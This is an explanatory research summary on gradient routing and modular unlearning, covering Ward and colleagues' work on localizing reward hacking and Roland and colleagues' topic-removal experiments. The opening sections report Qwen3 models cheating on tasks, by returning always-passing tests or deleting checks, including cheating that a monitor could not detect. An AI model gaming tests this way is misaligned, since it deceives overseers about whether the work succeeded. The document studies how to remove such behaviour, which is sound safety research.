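Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied gradient routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in ways its designers did not intend. They froze a trained model and added two sets of new neurons to each MLP, one to keep and one to delete. During reinforcement learning, a monitor checked answers for reward hacking. Flagged answers trained only the neurons meant for deletion, while other answers trained both sets.

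In one task, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target and return both a solution and a program to test it. It could cheat by returning a test that always passed, or by removing the check that it had used each number once. The monitor could detect only the first kind of cheating. When the researchers penalised detected cheating, the model stopped using trivial tests but removed the check in about 26 percent of its attempts. With gradient routing, it cheated with trivial tests in up to 38 percent of attempts before the module was deleted, and almost never cheated in any way afterwards. Its success rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's.

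The undetectable methods had not become more common during this training, so there was little undetected cheating for deletion to remove. Ward and colleagues got similar results on simpler tasks, including some where the model used undetectable methods throughout training. They call their evidence for absorption weak because informal tests on these tasks did not show the clear difference in updates that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

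The largest test, on Qwen3-32B, used recorded solutions to programming tasks instead of reinforcement learning. Even when a prompt told the trained model to cheat, it never did so on 99 new tasks, while the original model cheated on about 30 percent of them. The original weights were still there, so removing the remaining new neurons would bring that behaviour back. The training had made the model less likely to cheat without removing its knowledge of how to do so. The researchers trained only one model for each method in this test.

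### What a filtered model still has

Most of these experiments treat a filtered or retrained model as the target, but such a model may still have the concept. Roland and colleagues show this with a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They sorted the stories into 48 topics and made four of the topics removable. The table gives average compute ratios.

| Method | Retained topics | Forgotten topics | Forgotten topics after fine-tuning |
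|---|---|---|---|
| Modules | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The lowest highlighted ratios are for stories about a deadline or time limit, at 0.61 with that module deleted and 0.65 for a filtered model. The filtered model had never trained on a story from this category, but it predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model does about two thirds of the way through training. It had learned from other stories how characters speak and how plots develop, and some of those stories may have mentioned clocks or people running late. The similar ratios show that the module held most of what the deadline stories taught, but the model that remains after deletion may still have the concept of a deadline.

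A ratio of 0.6 means that the model does as well as an ordinary model given 60 percent of the training, not that it has 60 percent of the knowledge. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later. If loss were proportional to s^(−0.1), where s is the amount of training and the exponent is made up for illustration, a ratio of 0.6 would correspond to a loss only about 5 percent higher than the fully trained ordinary model's.

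The average loss can also fail to reveal a concept because most words in a virology paper have little to do with virology. In an example sentence about a dormant virus, deleting the module made specialist words such as "latency" and "viral" harder to predict but had little effect on ordinary ones. An auditor interested in one dangerous procedure would need to test the model on that procedure, since the model could have learned it and still have a high average loss on virology.

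Shilov and colleagues found that the loss on individual tokens had risen across much of the biology text, not just in a few extreme cases, which makes a superficial effect less likely. But they too relied on loss, because their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities.

Entangled concepts limit all these methods. Knowledge about making vaccines overlaps with knowledge about making biological weapons, and a developer may want to keep one and remove the other. If the two depend on the same facts, a module for weapons can hold only what the model didn't learn from studying vaccines. Deleting the module leaves the shared facts, and a capable model may be able to use them to work out some of what was deleted. Filtering has the same problem if the filter keeps the papers on vaccines.

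### Training after the audit

Before releasing a language model, developers normally train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Roland and colleagues do not know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. If the modules are on during this training, the shared parameters could learn something that only a module held before. If they are off, the model may relearn part of a removed topic from examples that mention it. Ghosal and colleagues also leave open how to train their model further while keeping each article removable.

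Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used the method in its production models, according to Roland and colleagues. Until someone tests the method through all the later stages of training, an auditor would have to repeat the relearning test on the finished model, and again after any update that could have taught the model the topic.
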